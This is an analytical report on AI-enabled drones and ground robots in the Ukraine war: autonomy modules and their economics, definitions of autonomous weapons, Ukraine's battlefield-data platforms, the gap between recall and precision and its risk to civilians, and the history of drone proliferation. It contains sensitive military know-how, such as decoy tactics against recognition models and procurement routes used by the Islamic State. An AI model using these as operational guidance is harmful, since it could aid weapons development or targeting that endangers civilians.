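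*Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. It also says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives only a goal and plans everything else, including its route. The Molniya flew a human-programmed route and made one choice at the end. Such limited selection was in combat use by late 2026 but was far less common than terminal guidance.

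### Coordination between machines

Drones can share a radio network, or they can divide up a task among themselves. Only the second makes them a swarm.

A drone far behind the front can hunt a moving vehicle if a pilot can see through its camera or if its software can choose targets. Otherwise it can hit only fixed coordinates. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes mesh networks in the long-range drones that Russia sends against Kyiv. Each drone relays the others' signals, so video and commands can travel farther than any single small transmitter could send them. This extends remote control and so reduces the need for software to select targets.

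In a swarm, the machines would exchange information and adjust to one another without a person directing each one. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had carried out only small experiments with swarms. Drones that fly in a group are not necessarily swarming. The six drones at Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they cannot have been coordinating by radio in flight. Any network also brings back the weakness that autonomy was meant to remove, because the enemy can detect and jam radio links.

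For now, people do most of the coordinating, with help from software such as Delta. CSIS estimated in June 2026 that a single FPV strike still took three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer and a commander.

### Why firms sell autonomy as a module

Ukrainian companies usually develop one function at a time and sell it as a module that fits many machines. The module made by the company The Fourth Law is a camera and a small computer board with software. It fits between the two rails that normally hold an FPV's front camera. When CSIS spoke to the company, the module cost $50 to $100, and dozens of drone makers had already built it into their products.

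A chip at that price cannot run a large AI model, so developers use small ones. A network that only has to pick out military vehicles in footage from one type of camera needs much less computing power than one meant to recognise anything anywhere. The defence ministry's developers found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were also more accurate than a single large one. Small models are quicker to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage, but their narrow training means that a model trained for summer fields may do badly in snow.

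Modules spread easily because guidance software takes specialists and time to write and test, but an extra copy costs almost nothing. A company that sells a module to 30 drone makers can spread the development cost across all of them, so each maker pays only for the hardware, a share of the development and the work of fitting the module. Open-source software lowers the development cost further. The army also approves some modules as products, which lets it buy them separately from the drones.

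Fitting a module still takes some skill. ZIR System, which sells a target-recognition kit the size of a bar of soap, has ready-made settings for common FPVs, but adapting the kit to a new drone can take several weeks to a month. Makers of fixed-wing drones also have to work out the balance and camera position themselves. Using autonomous functions is easier, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to do so in less than a day.

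Ground robots are at an earlier stage. A drone flying straight at a tank crosses mostly empty air, whereas a ground robot has to judge mud, craters and fallen trees. Tencore, the Ukrainian company that makes the TerMIT robot, sells a module called AI KIT for this purpose. When the radio link fails, the robot continues under rules its operators set beforehand. Off-road, it looks for a passable route or tracks that other vehicles have left. It judges only the size and nature of an obstacle, without needing to identify it. At night it uses a thermal camera.

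Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that the 429th Achilles brigade tried AI KIT in late August 2026 on a combat mission whose route took 17 hours. Tencore calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports that by November Tencore had delivered more than 20 kits and had scheduled another 210. The delivered and scheduled kits together equal about 1.5% of the number of ground robots the army received in 2025.

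Tencore has not been entirely consistent about what the kit can do. In November its chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said the main function was to keep working after completely losing signal and position. In December the company said it was still working on movement without an operator, communications or satellite navigation, and that most of the missions its customers wanted required this. The current kit can probably handle an interruption but not yet a whole mission on its own.

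### What a module does for the hit rate

The most quoted figures for the value of autonomy come from the 2025 CSIS study, which reports that drones steering themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, against 10 to 20% for drones under manual control. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar interviewed people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct, but CSIS did not run a trial or analyse strike records. Some of the interviewees sold the technology, and they may all have been repeating the same estimate.

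The modules may raise hit rates by less than the three to four times that CSIS reports. According to the study's other numbers, highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50% of the time without a module, so a rise to 70 or 80% would multiply their hit rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. If good units received the modules first, part of the reported difference came from the pilots.

Later evidence does not confirm the figure. In 2025 the defence ministry counted about one video-confirmed strike for every four FPVs delivered. If most FPVs had carried modules that worked three times out of four, the total should have been much higher. The comparison is rough because many drones never flew and some hits went unrecorded, but it suggests that few drones had modules or that the modules did worse in ordinary use.

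Reports from 2026 describe working products but give no measurements of their performance in combat. NPR watched The Fourth Law's drone lock onto an old car on a dirt road and follow it while the pilot did nothing, but that was the company's own test. For ground robots, Vasylichenko says AI KIT has saved more than 30% of "assets", a figure he took from a commander's audio message. Modules very likely raise the hit rate, but the size of the increase is still unknown.

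### When a module pays for itself

An army can decide whether to buy a module without knowing the exact hit rate. Let *c* be the price of a drone, *p* the hit rate without a module and *q* the hit rate with one. It takes 1/*p* drones on average to get one hit, so each hit costs *c*/*p*. With a module that costs *m*, each hit costs (*c* + *m*)/*q*. The two are equal when

*m* = *c*(*q*/*p* − 1).

Any module cheaper than this saves money. For a $400 drone, using the middle of the CSIS ranges, the hit rate rises from 15% without the module to 75% with it. That is five times as high, so the limit is 400 × (5 − 1) = $1,600. If the true rates are 30% and 45%, the limit falls to 400 × (1.5 − 1) = $200.

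| Hit rate without module | Hit rate with module | Break-even price | Cost per hit without module | Cost per hit with a $100 module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | $1,600 | $2,667 | $667 |
| 30% | 75% | $600 | $1,333 | $667 |
| 30% | 45% | $200 | $1,333 | $1,111 |
| 30% | 36% | $80 | $1,333 | $1,389 |

A $100 module has to raise the hit rate by only a quarter to justify its price, for example from 30% to 37.5%. The Fourth Law's module could therefore be a good purchase even if the CSIS figures are far too high. A $300 computer would have to raise the rate by three quarters, from 30% to 52.5%, which is a strong reason to use small models on cheap chips.

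The formula leaves out the cost of the explosive charge each mission uses and the time of several soldiers, whom the enemy may find and attack. Counting these raises *c* and makes a module more valuable. But a hit that only damages a tank is worth less than one that destroys it, so *q* should be lower if guided drones strike less precisely than a good pilot.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

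States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely mix up the existing categories. The most developed definition is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), but a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, so the wording may change.

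Under the 2023 directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks is a specific group, but "tanks" in general, or one model of tank, is not. Because the distinction depends on who selects the target, a drone can navigate, recognise, track and share information by itself and still be semi-autonomous.

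Under the directive, a drone that its pilot has locked onto a lorry is semi-autonomous, and terminal guidance is given as an example. If the tracker slips and the drone hits a different lorry, that would count as a failure, but the drone would still be semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage.

A drone sent into an area to find a target is harder to classify. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists this among the common uses for models trained on its data, and describes the drone as entering a designated area, detecting a target by itself and acting "in accordance with the mission logic". This wording covers a drone that attacks any artillery piece it finds, which is autonomous because the operator chose only a place and a type of target. It also covers a drone that sends back a picture and waits for approval, which is semi-autonomous.

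Whether the drone at Zaporizhzhia selected its own target is less clear than the headlines suggested. If the operator picked the petrol station and the software only chose where on the site to strike, an American lawyer could argue that a person had selected the target. That argument fails if the drone would have attacked any propane tank or vehicle it recognised along the way. The answer depends on the code and the mission settings, which an outside observer could not determine from the strike itself.

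The directive counts an interceptor drone that picks its own target as an autonomous weapon, even if a soldier supervises it and can call it off. The Fourth Law described such a plan to CSIS, in which sentry drones in front of a trench would watch the sky, detect an incoming FPV, take off and ram it. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks from its special senior review, provided they strike objects and not people. This exemption covers the defence of installations with personnel, which might include a trench, but it would not cover an interceptor that loses contact after launch, since nobody could then supervise it. An interceptor that an operator sends after one particular Shahed is semi-autonomous, even if it locks on only after launch.

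Two drones with the same hardware can differ in whether a person chooses their targets, because that can depend on a software setting. An inspector who finds a camera and a chip on a drone therefore learns little about how its targets are chosen.

### How much the human choice means

Makers say that people remain in charge. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target, and the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, compared its drones to calculators. This is a fair description of a drone that a pilot locks onto a lorry, because the pilot sees the lorry and decides to hit it, and the software steers.

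The test team described how people use the present product. Their account gives less assurance about later versions, which could work differently on much the same hardware. Azhnyuk also told NPR that this kind of software can be used to choose a target autonomously. The company plan he described to CSIS includes automatic targeting, and its eventual aim is a drone that takes off, attacks and returns in radio silence, so a pilot could not approve the strike.

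A person who gives the final approval may also contribute little to the decision. Molfar recounts a 2025 warning by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that operators can trust software too much when it proposes the targets. The faster the proposals arrive, the less time operators have to check each one, until they are approving targets without checking them. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the American definition should cover software that assigns targets to many weapons, because the important choice may be made before any drone takes off.

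Attackers also have an incentive to skip the human check. Molfar argues that an attacker with enough cheap drones can accept a 25% error rate because the number of drones makes up for it. That is true of the military result, but each error may still be a strike on a home or a passer-by, and the attacker's cost per hit does not include that harm.

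## Battlefield data: how combat footage becomes a model

The images developers use to train a drone's software strongly affect how often it mistakes a home or a passer-by for a target. In Ukraine, many of those images come from the war. Battlefield data is the video, thermal images, sensor readings and strike records that armies collect in combat. Even a routine flight log can be useful because it records what happened to the radio link when the enemy jammed the drone (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025, *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*).

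In March 2026 Ukraine's government approved a scheme that lets private firms and allied countries train models on its battlefield data. No country had offered this before, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that foreign allies and companies had been asking for access because models need such data to learn how people and machines look and behave in combat.

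### Collecting and labelling

More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Much of the video goes into the Delta battlefield map to show different units the same targets, so training data is largely a by-product of the fighting.

Delta and a non-profit system called OCHI both store combat footage. The Express Tribune (2024) reported that OCHI brings together video from more than 15,000 drone crews and had gathered 2 million hours of it since 2022.

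Very little of this footage ends up in a training set. Ukraine's main set has 5 million annotated frames, which are single images in which people or software have marked and named the objects. At 25 frames a second, a common rate for video, these would play for about 56 hours, compared with OCHI's 2 million hours of footage.

There are good reasons to discard so much. Two neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a network learns practically nothing from the second, and long stretches of a flight show only fields. The ministry says the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, which works out at between 50 and 500 frames per flight. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, says developers need examples such as a tank from different angles, an explosion in a thermal image, and vehicles trying to hide.

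Someone then has to draw a box around each object and name it. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labelling the data and training the model are always the slowest and most expensive part of the work. In his experience, label quality matters far more than model quality.

A network trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the errors. If a labeller marks a haystack as a tank or overlooks a tank under a net, the network learns to classify haystacks as tanks or netted tanks as background. Developers can save time by having an older model draw the boxes and people correct them. But a tired labeller may miss the same tanks the older model missed, and the new model then learns to miss them too.

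### Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine runs two platforms on which firms can train models with this data, and news reports sometimes treat them as one. One of them, Avengers Labs, holds the 5 million frames. The defence ministry centre that developed Delta also built Avengers Labs, and most of the platform's data comes from Delta. The data covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. The ministry opened the platform to Ukrainian defence companies in August 2026.

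The Brave1 Dataroom is narrower, and its first purpose was to help interceptor drones find and hit other drones by themselves. It began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, chiefly Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The images come from different sensors, weather conditions and times of day. Brave1 set up the Dataroom with several ministries and military bodies and with Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose software the Dataroom runs on.

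| | Avengers Labs | Brave1 Dataroom |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | the team behind Delta | Brave1 and state partners, with Palantir |
| Data | 5 million annotated frames of ground and aerial targets | visual and thermal images of aerial targets |
| Main use | target recognition for many kinds of machine | detecting and intercepting drones |
| Open to | approved Ukrainian firms and foreign partners | Ukrainian developers that pass a security check |
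| Known users | Ukrainian firms, Britain, Denmark | more than 100 Ukrainian companies |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* gives the number of companies with access, but not the number that have put a working model on a drone. It also reports that one Brave1 participant can automate 95% of the interception process, which doesn't indicate how often the interceptor hits.

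Separate collections make sense because recognising targets in the air is a different problem from recognising them on the ground. A Shahed crosses a mostly empty sky, and few civilian objects share its shape, whereas a lorry has to be told apart from other lorries. Tasks also differ within air defence. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different challenge from following a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that each task needs its own training and testing.

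### Who may enter

Cabinet Resolution 310 of 12 March 2026 sets out the rules for the ministry's scheme. The law firm Asters summarises them in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company may apply if it already has a recognised place in the defence market, for example as a supplier to the ministry's procurement agency, a contractor under a state defence contract or an enterprise the state considers critical to the armed forces. A start-up that has never sold anything to the state may still qualify by joining the electronic register of firms that compete for state contracts.

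Applicants must also show that they have no ties to Russia. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine excludes companies that have owners or managers with Russian links, own businesses in Russia, operate in occupied territory, or are under Ukrainian or international sanctions.

A company sends the ministry a letter with its documents, and the ministry has 30 days to review them. If the company qualifies, they sign an agreement that sets where and for how long the company may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor it, whether it may bring in subcontractors and what happens if it breaks the terms. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, and no agreement gives a company exclusive use of the data.

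Foreign defence ministries can join under a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution bars Russia, states with serious failings in controlling money laundering and terrorist financing, states under EU restrictions on arms transfers, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. Exporting the resulting military software also requires a permit from Ukraine's export control service.

### Training without a download

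The central rule is that users may not extract, copy or pass on the data. Developers send in the code that trains and tests a model, and the training runs on the ministry's platform, where the footage stays. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, described this arrangement to UNITED24 Media. The platform follows guidelines from the American standards institute NIST, and large firms audit it every year. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it.

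Training inside the platform works much as it does elsewhere. The network predicts boxes in a frame, and the program compares them with the labels and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, developers test the network on frames not used in training, which should come from different flights. If frame 100 of a flight is in the training set and frame 101 is in the test set, the network can score well by memorizing the scene.

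The finished model has to leave the platform to run on a drone. The ban on downloads therefore protects the footage, but every drone running the model carries what it learned from that footage.

Combat exposes the model to things it was not trained on. If Russian crews start covering their vehicles with a new kind of net, for example, the software may stop marking the vehicles. A labeller who can still see them in the video can mark them, and a developer can add those frames to the next round of training. The ministry says it keeps adding new data to Avengers Labs.

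This correction works best when a person is watching the drone's video. A drone that attacks in radio silence sends back no video of its last seconds, so nobody learns what its camera showed when it made an error unless another drone filmed the strike or someone recovered the wreck. More autonomy can therefore reduce the evidence about the errors that most need correcting.

### Britain, Denmark and an American library

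Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs. President Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. In return, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies.

Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, have joined pilot projects under the deal. One project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that can detect people approaching a military base. The government lists protesters among those it wants to detect and suggests airports, prisons and railways as later sites. The government describes one other project, which will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Britain is also considering using the data for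 "decision support and target identification functions", according to a defence source quoted in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026).

On 25 September Britain invited companies to propose uses for the platform. It will choose up to 12, which will train their models without the data leaving Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Proposals must benefit both countries, and the main subject is software for drone swarms (Großwald, 2026, *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms*). Britain also wants systems that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

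Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay is a disadvantage for the British firms, because footage of the newest camouflage is the most useful for training their models. How much this matters depends on whether the delay lasts days or months, and Ukraine has not published that figure.

Denmark followed in November. The Danish and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent on AI and data, and Denmark is joining Avengers Labs, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). A joint working group is to coordinate the work.

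Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling firm in Virginia, already offers Ukrainian footage outside this system. It added more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to its commercial library in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The firm has a separate contract worth up to $708 million to label images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency that analyses satellite and aerial pictures. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, would not say where the footage came from. Approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries, including the United States, can obtain it, and Kant also expects civilian customers, for example in parcel delivery.

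The American collection is measured in hours and the Ukrainian one in frames, so the two figures can't be compared directly. At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours contain 45 billion frames, too many for any firm to have people draw boxes on them all. Either software did most of the labelling or the labels cover only selected moments. The size of the American library is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on it would be better than one from Avengers Labs.

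### What the 70% figure leaves out

The most prominent evidence for the value of Ukraine's data is the 70% detection rate that the ministry reports for the software in Delta. This rate, which developers call recall, is the share of real targets that the software finds. Calculating it requires a list of all the targets actually present, and the ministry does not explain how it made that list.

The usual method is to run the software on footage that people have already labelled and count how many of the labelled targets it finds. This count leaves out any tank hidden so well that neither people nor software noticed it. If the footage contained such tanks, the software would have found less than 70% of all real targets.

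Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. Software that marked every object in every frame as a target would have 100% recall but be useless. Users need to know the software's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

Suppose the software examines a million objects, of which 1,000 are enemy targets. If it finds 70% of the targets, it produces 700 true alerts. If it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 999,000 objects, it produces 9,990 false alerts. Only about 6.5% of the 10,690 alerts are then correct.

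In general, if there are *T* targets among *N* objects, the software finds a share *r* of the targets and it raises a false alarm for a share *f* of the rest, then

precision = *rT* / (*rT* + *f*(*N* − *T*)).

Apart from the 70%, the numbers below are illustrations.

| Objects | Targets | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
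| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 700 | about 100 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 700 | 90 | 89% |

The last row has the same software and 1% false-alarm rate as the first, but one object in ten is a target instead of one in a thousand. That might describe a stretch of front line that civilians have left, while the first row is closer to a town. The same model can thus earn the trust of soldiers at the front and then raise mostly false alarms over a city.

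Real systems can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection in several consecutive frames, and a commander can limit the search to an area where intelligence has already located enemy vehicles. The ministry's developers may well have brought the false-alarm rate far below 1%. In the example, the rate would have to be below about 0.07%, or one object in 1,400, for most alerts to be correct.

How much a false alert matters depends on what follows it. Myronenko says that in Delta, the software recommends an engagement and an operator decides. If each false alert takes five seconds to dismiss, 9,990 of them take almost 14 hours of work but harm nobody. In a drone that attacks whatever it recognises, any of those alerts could lead to a strike on a bus. The 70% finding in Delta is therefore not evidence that the same model would be safe to arm, and Britain would need the missing false-alarm figure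 before using the data to identify targets.

### Old footage, decoys and civilians

A model's accuracy also declines as the battlefield changes. Crews weld new cages onto their tanks, and the enemy brings in equipment that was rare when labellers tagged the footage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this decline post-deployment drift. It also warns of brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant.

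In their example, developers might train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, and it could then do worse in the tropics or East Asia without anyone noticing. This matters to Ukraine's partners because almost all of the footage on Ukraine's platforms presumably comes from one region and shows one enemy's equipment. That may be close to ideal for Denmark, which fears the same enemy, but a country with other neighbours would be buying a much less useful product.

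The enemy also deliberately changes what drones see by using decoys such as inflatable tanks. Developers can add these decoys to the training set, but only after someone has lost a drone to one and identified the target as fake, which the drone's video may not show. Thermal images help because they show the heat of a real tank's engine, although the enemy can imitate it by putting a heater inside the decoy. Strike records also help, because a destroyed decoy burns differently from a real tank.

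Training labels can endanger civilians because a network trained to recognise "infantry" or "vehicle" learns what these look like from above, not a person's legal status. Soldiers drive ordinary vans and ride motorcycles, and if labellers correctly mark those as military, the network may learn to treat a van on a damaged road as a target. A farmer with a long tool can resemble a soldier with a rifle, especially in a thermal image a few dozen pixels high.

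Front-line footage can make this worse, because most civilians have fled the places where it was filmed. The training data may then contain thousands of military vans and hardly any civilian ones. Mistakes in past strikes can also enter the data. If a pilot hit a civilian car thinking it was military, and a labeller accepted the pilot's account, the next model trained on that footage would learn to make the same mistake. Whether Ukraine checks for this is not public.

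Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, and that these failures can be hard to detect because nobody can fully trace how a model reached its answer. Tsvok wants Ukraine's systems to explain why they propose an action. An explanation could help an operator who has time to read it, but it would do little for a person near a drone that has already lost contact with its operator. UNITED24 Media reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross opposes automated targeting without human oversight.

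### Can the state control who has good models?

Good recognition models need recent, well-labelled combat footage, and the Ukrainian state holds the best collection of it. The state might therefore be able to control the whole field by deciding who gets good models, even if it has no control over the hundreds of workshops that build the drones.

Kot and colleagues offer a theoretical basis for this, describing battlefield data as an "artificial club good". Any number of firms can use the same footage without depleting it, but its owner can exclude non-members. They argue that defence ministries have a duty to manage the club. Avengers Labs comes close to this idea, with its membership criteria, contracts and restricted access. The ministry also says that private companies could almost never build a dataset of similar size and quality.

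Labelled combat footage is needed, but for fewer tasks than the argument assumes. Recognition and any weapon that selects its own targets depend on it, while simple tracking and navigation without satellites do not. Even where the data is needed, it is not enough on its own. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by terrain images, told Euromaidan Press that a team of engineers handed such data would first ask what they were meant to do with it. An attacker who does not care about false alarms can also manage with a much worse model than an army that does.

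The state also does not control all of the data. OCHI had its 2 million hours of footage before Avengers Labs opened to anyone. Enabled Intelligence has footage whose origin it has not disclosed. Lancelot Systems, a German company working in Ukraine, had trained its AI on "millions" of videos by March 2026, according to its founder, Merlin Hipp. Drone makers routinely log their own flights. Kot and colleagues fear that, unless the government asserts its rights to such data, every new company in Ukraine will add another private store that the state cannot use. Britain's defence ministry has admitted to the same problem, with suppliers and other outside parties holding much of its data.

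Units on both sides also post strike videos online, where anyone can download and label them. The videos make poor training data on their own, because editors compress and crop them and mostly choose successful hits, so they include few misses or empty fields. But they are free, and a developer can combine them with ordinary aerial images.

The state also relies on outsiders to store and process the data it does hold. The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software, and Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, says that Ukraine uses cloud systems based abroad. Storing data abroad protects it from Russian missiles, but Ukraine's control over it depends partly on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them.

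The hardest problem for the argument is that a model still works after the firm's access to the data ends. The ministry can set an end date and stop a firm from training again, but it cannot remove what an existing model has learned. A contract can forbid the firm to keep using the model or to share it, and a court can punish a firm that does so, but neither helps once someone the court cannot punish has a copy. The enemy can also recover a model from a crashed drone, much as Ukrainian investigators read the unencrypted memory of the computers in the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would make this harder.

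The ministry's leverage over firms comes mainly from its control of new footage. A firm that breaks its agreement stops receiving that footage, and its model gets worse as the enemy's equipment and camouflage change. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence technology, thinks constant updating is Ukraine's main advantage over Western countries that train on satellite images and mock-up targets. Losing updates matters to firms that want to stay at the front of the market, but it has little effect on a buyer who needs only to recognise older tanks that will look much the same in five years. The ministry's leverage would also weaken if the fighting stopped, because equipment and camouflage would change more slowly and old models would stay useful for longer.

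None of this gives Ukraine any control over Russia, which films the same battlefield. Russia's footage of Ukrainian equipment is more useful to it than Ukraine's pictures of Russian tanks. Russia's weakness has been organisation. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press in March 2026 that Russia was still trying to develop a system like Delta, and that it had been unable to save much of its drone footage because it had relied on Western servers. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the American research organisation CNA, also judged Russia to be behind.

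That gap may not last. Russia needs cloud storage, and Euromaidan Press expects China would provide it in exchange for money or access to the data. China's developers could then train on footage from a large drone war their own army has not fought, regardless of what Ukraine's resolution allows.

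## Proliferation and diffusion: what earlier drones show

Proliferation is the transfer of weapons, parts or designs to new holders. Diffusion is the adoption of a capability by new users, including the skill and organisation to use it. People often treat the two as the same, but an army can acquire drones, combat footage or a trained model and still be unable to fight with them.

Myanmar's military is an example of proliferation without diffusion. ACLED, which counts violent events in conflicts, reports in *The war from the sky* (2025) that the military had flown drones since 2014 and built them since 2016. It also owned armed Chinese CH-3 drones. Yet in 2024, three years into a civil war, Reuters found that it was not using the CH-3s to attack and had apparently not deployed most of the commercial drones it had just bought. Reuters could not establish why. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s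 War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, blames old doctrine, slow central purchasing and an air force that already controlled the sky.

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes how Iraqi forces in Iraq in 2017 watched the Islamic State drop small bombs from modified hobby drones and began doing the same to the Islamic State. The method spread even though neither side had supplied the other with anything.

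Export controls, which can stop shipments, could not have stopped the Iraqis from copying what they saw. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin uses the terms a little differently, applying "proliferation" to nuclear weapons and "diffusion" to technologies that anyone can buy. Under the definitions used here, a hobby drone that sits in an army's storeroom has proliferated but not diffused.

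### Four predictions

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, a force needs the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Cheap weapons that fit existing practices should therefore spread quickly, while expensive ones that disrupt them should stay with a few armies. But organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to judge its flexibility, and critics in the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size was the better measure.

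Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2016) argue in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* that most countries would fail earlier, when they tried to produce drones. They write that advanced weapons need laboratories, test sites and experience that countries cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using the weapons takes further organisation and infrastructure. They studied surveillance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power.

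A third view is that drones would spread but have limited effects. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, argued that a state with working air defences can shoot drones down because they fly low and slow. They expected drones to matter more to militant groups, and to rulers who doubt that their soldiers would fire on fellow citizens. Their forecast covered the drones of the time, and they warned that swarms, stealth or higher speeds could overturn it.

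Cronin (2020), in *Power to the People*, expected the largest change. For most of the twentieth century, governments could restrict major new weapons because these were expensive, hard to develop and secret. Today's digital technologies spread through shops, and hobbyists improve them, much as anarchists took up dynamite in the nineteenth century. Small groups can now do things that once required a national army. Cronin argues that states have tried to limit this spread but are failing.

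### The Islamic State, 2016–17

The Islamic State was planning armed drones by 2015, when its mission forms had a box to tick for "bombing". Conflict Armament Research's *Islamic State's weaponised drones* documents a workshop in the Iraqi city of Ramadi in February 2016. The Independent reported that investigators from the group, which traces weapons, found fuselages, wings and what looked like an abandoned production line there. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers.

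The group's drone bombings peaked in the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 a month. An American general counted 70 drones in the air within 24 hours. Military officials cited by Rassler estimated that the attacks killed a little over a dozen people, but one surgeon in Mosul reported at least ten wounded patients a day. The New Arab's *Killer toys* counts more than 200 attacks in the group's own media for 2017, which is a minimum because the group chose what to publish.

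Most of the equipment came from ordinary retailers. Rassler identifies at least 16 companies in seven or more countries. One buyer, Siful Haque Sujan, ordered the same batch of drone parts 12 times in a day, for over $16,000, and had the orders delivered to a Turkish town about an hour from territory the group held. Conflict Armament Research traced nine finished drones to seven sellers, from Lebanon to India. None of these sellers were among the companies Rassler identifies, so closing either supply line might have left the other intact.

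The dates suggest that arrests did not end the programme. An American strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh then arrested several of his associates, but the bombing peaked more than a year later. When police broke up the successor network in September 2017, reported drone sightings had already fallen to seven for the month. By then the Islamic State had lost Mosul, and American aircraft had destroyed workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who ran the drone supply. Jammers were also arriving in larger numbers, and the manufacturer DJI had programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria. These measures came too close together to separate their effects. The threat shrank but did not disappear. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *ISIS's use of drones in Syria and Iraq* shows drones that the Syrian army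 seized in December 2018.

This case supports Cronin on access, since the group did not need to buy anything from a government. But the Islamic State was a large organisation that governed cities, seized factories and ran weapons production with inspectors and standard forms. Rassler lists earlier groups that had sought or tried drones, including Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, the FARC in Colombia and al-Qaeda, and none had fielded anything comparable. Some of them tried before good hobby drones existed, which explains part of the difference. The rest seems to come from money and organisation, the factors Horowitz emphasises.

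### Iran, the Houthis and Russia

Iran has built military drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. In the 2010s its designs reached the Houthis, the movement that seized Yemen's capital in 2014. UN investigators reported in January 2018 that the Houthis' Qasef-1 attack drone was virtually identical to Iran's Ababil-T. The investigators concluded that the parts came from outside Yemen and that the Houthis probably assembled them.

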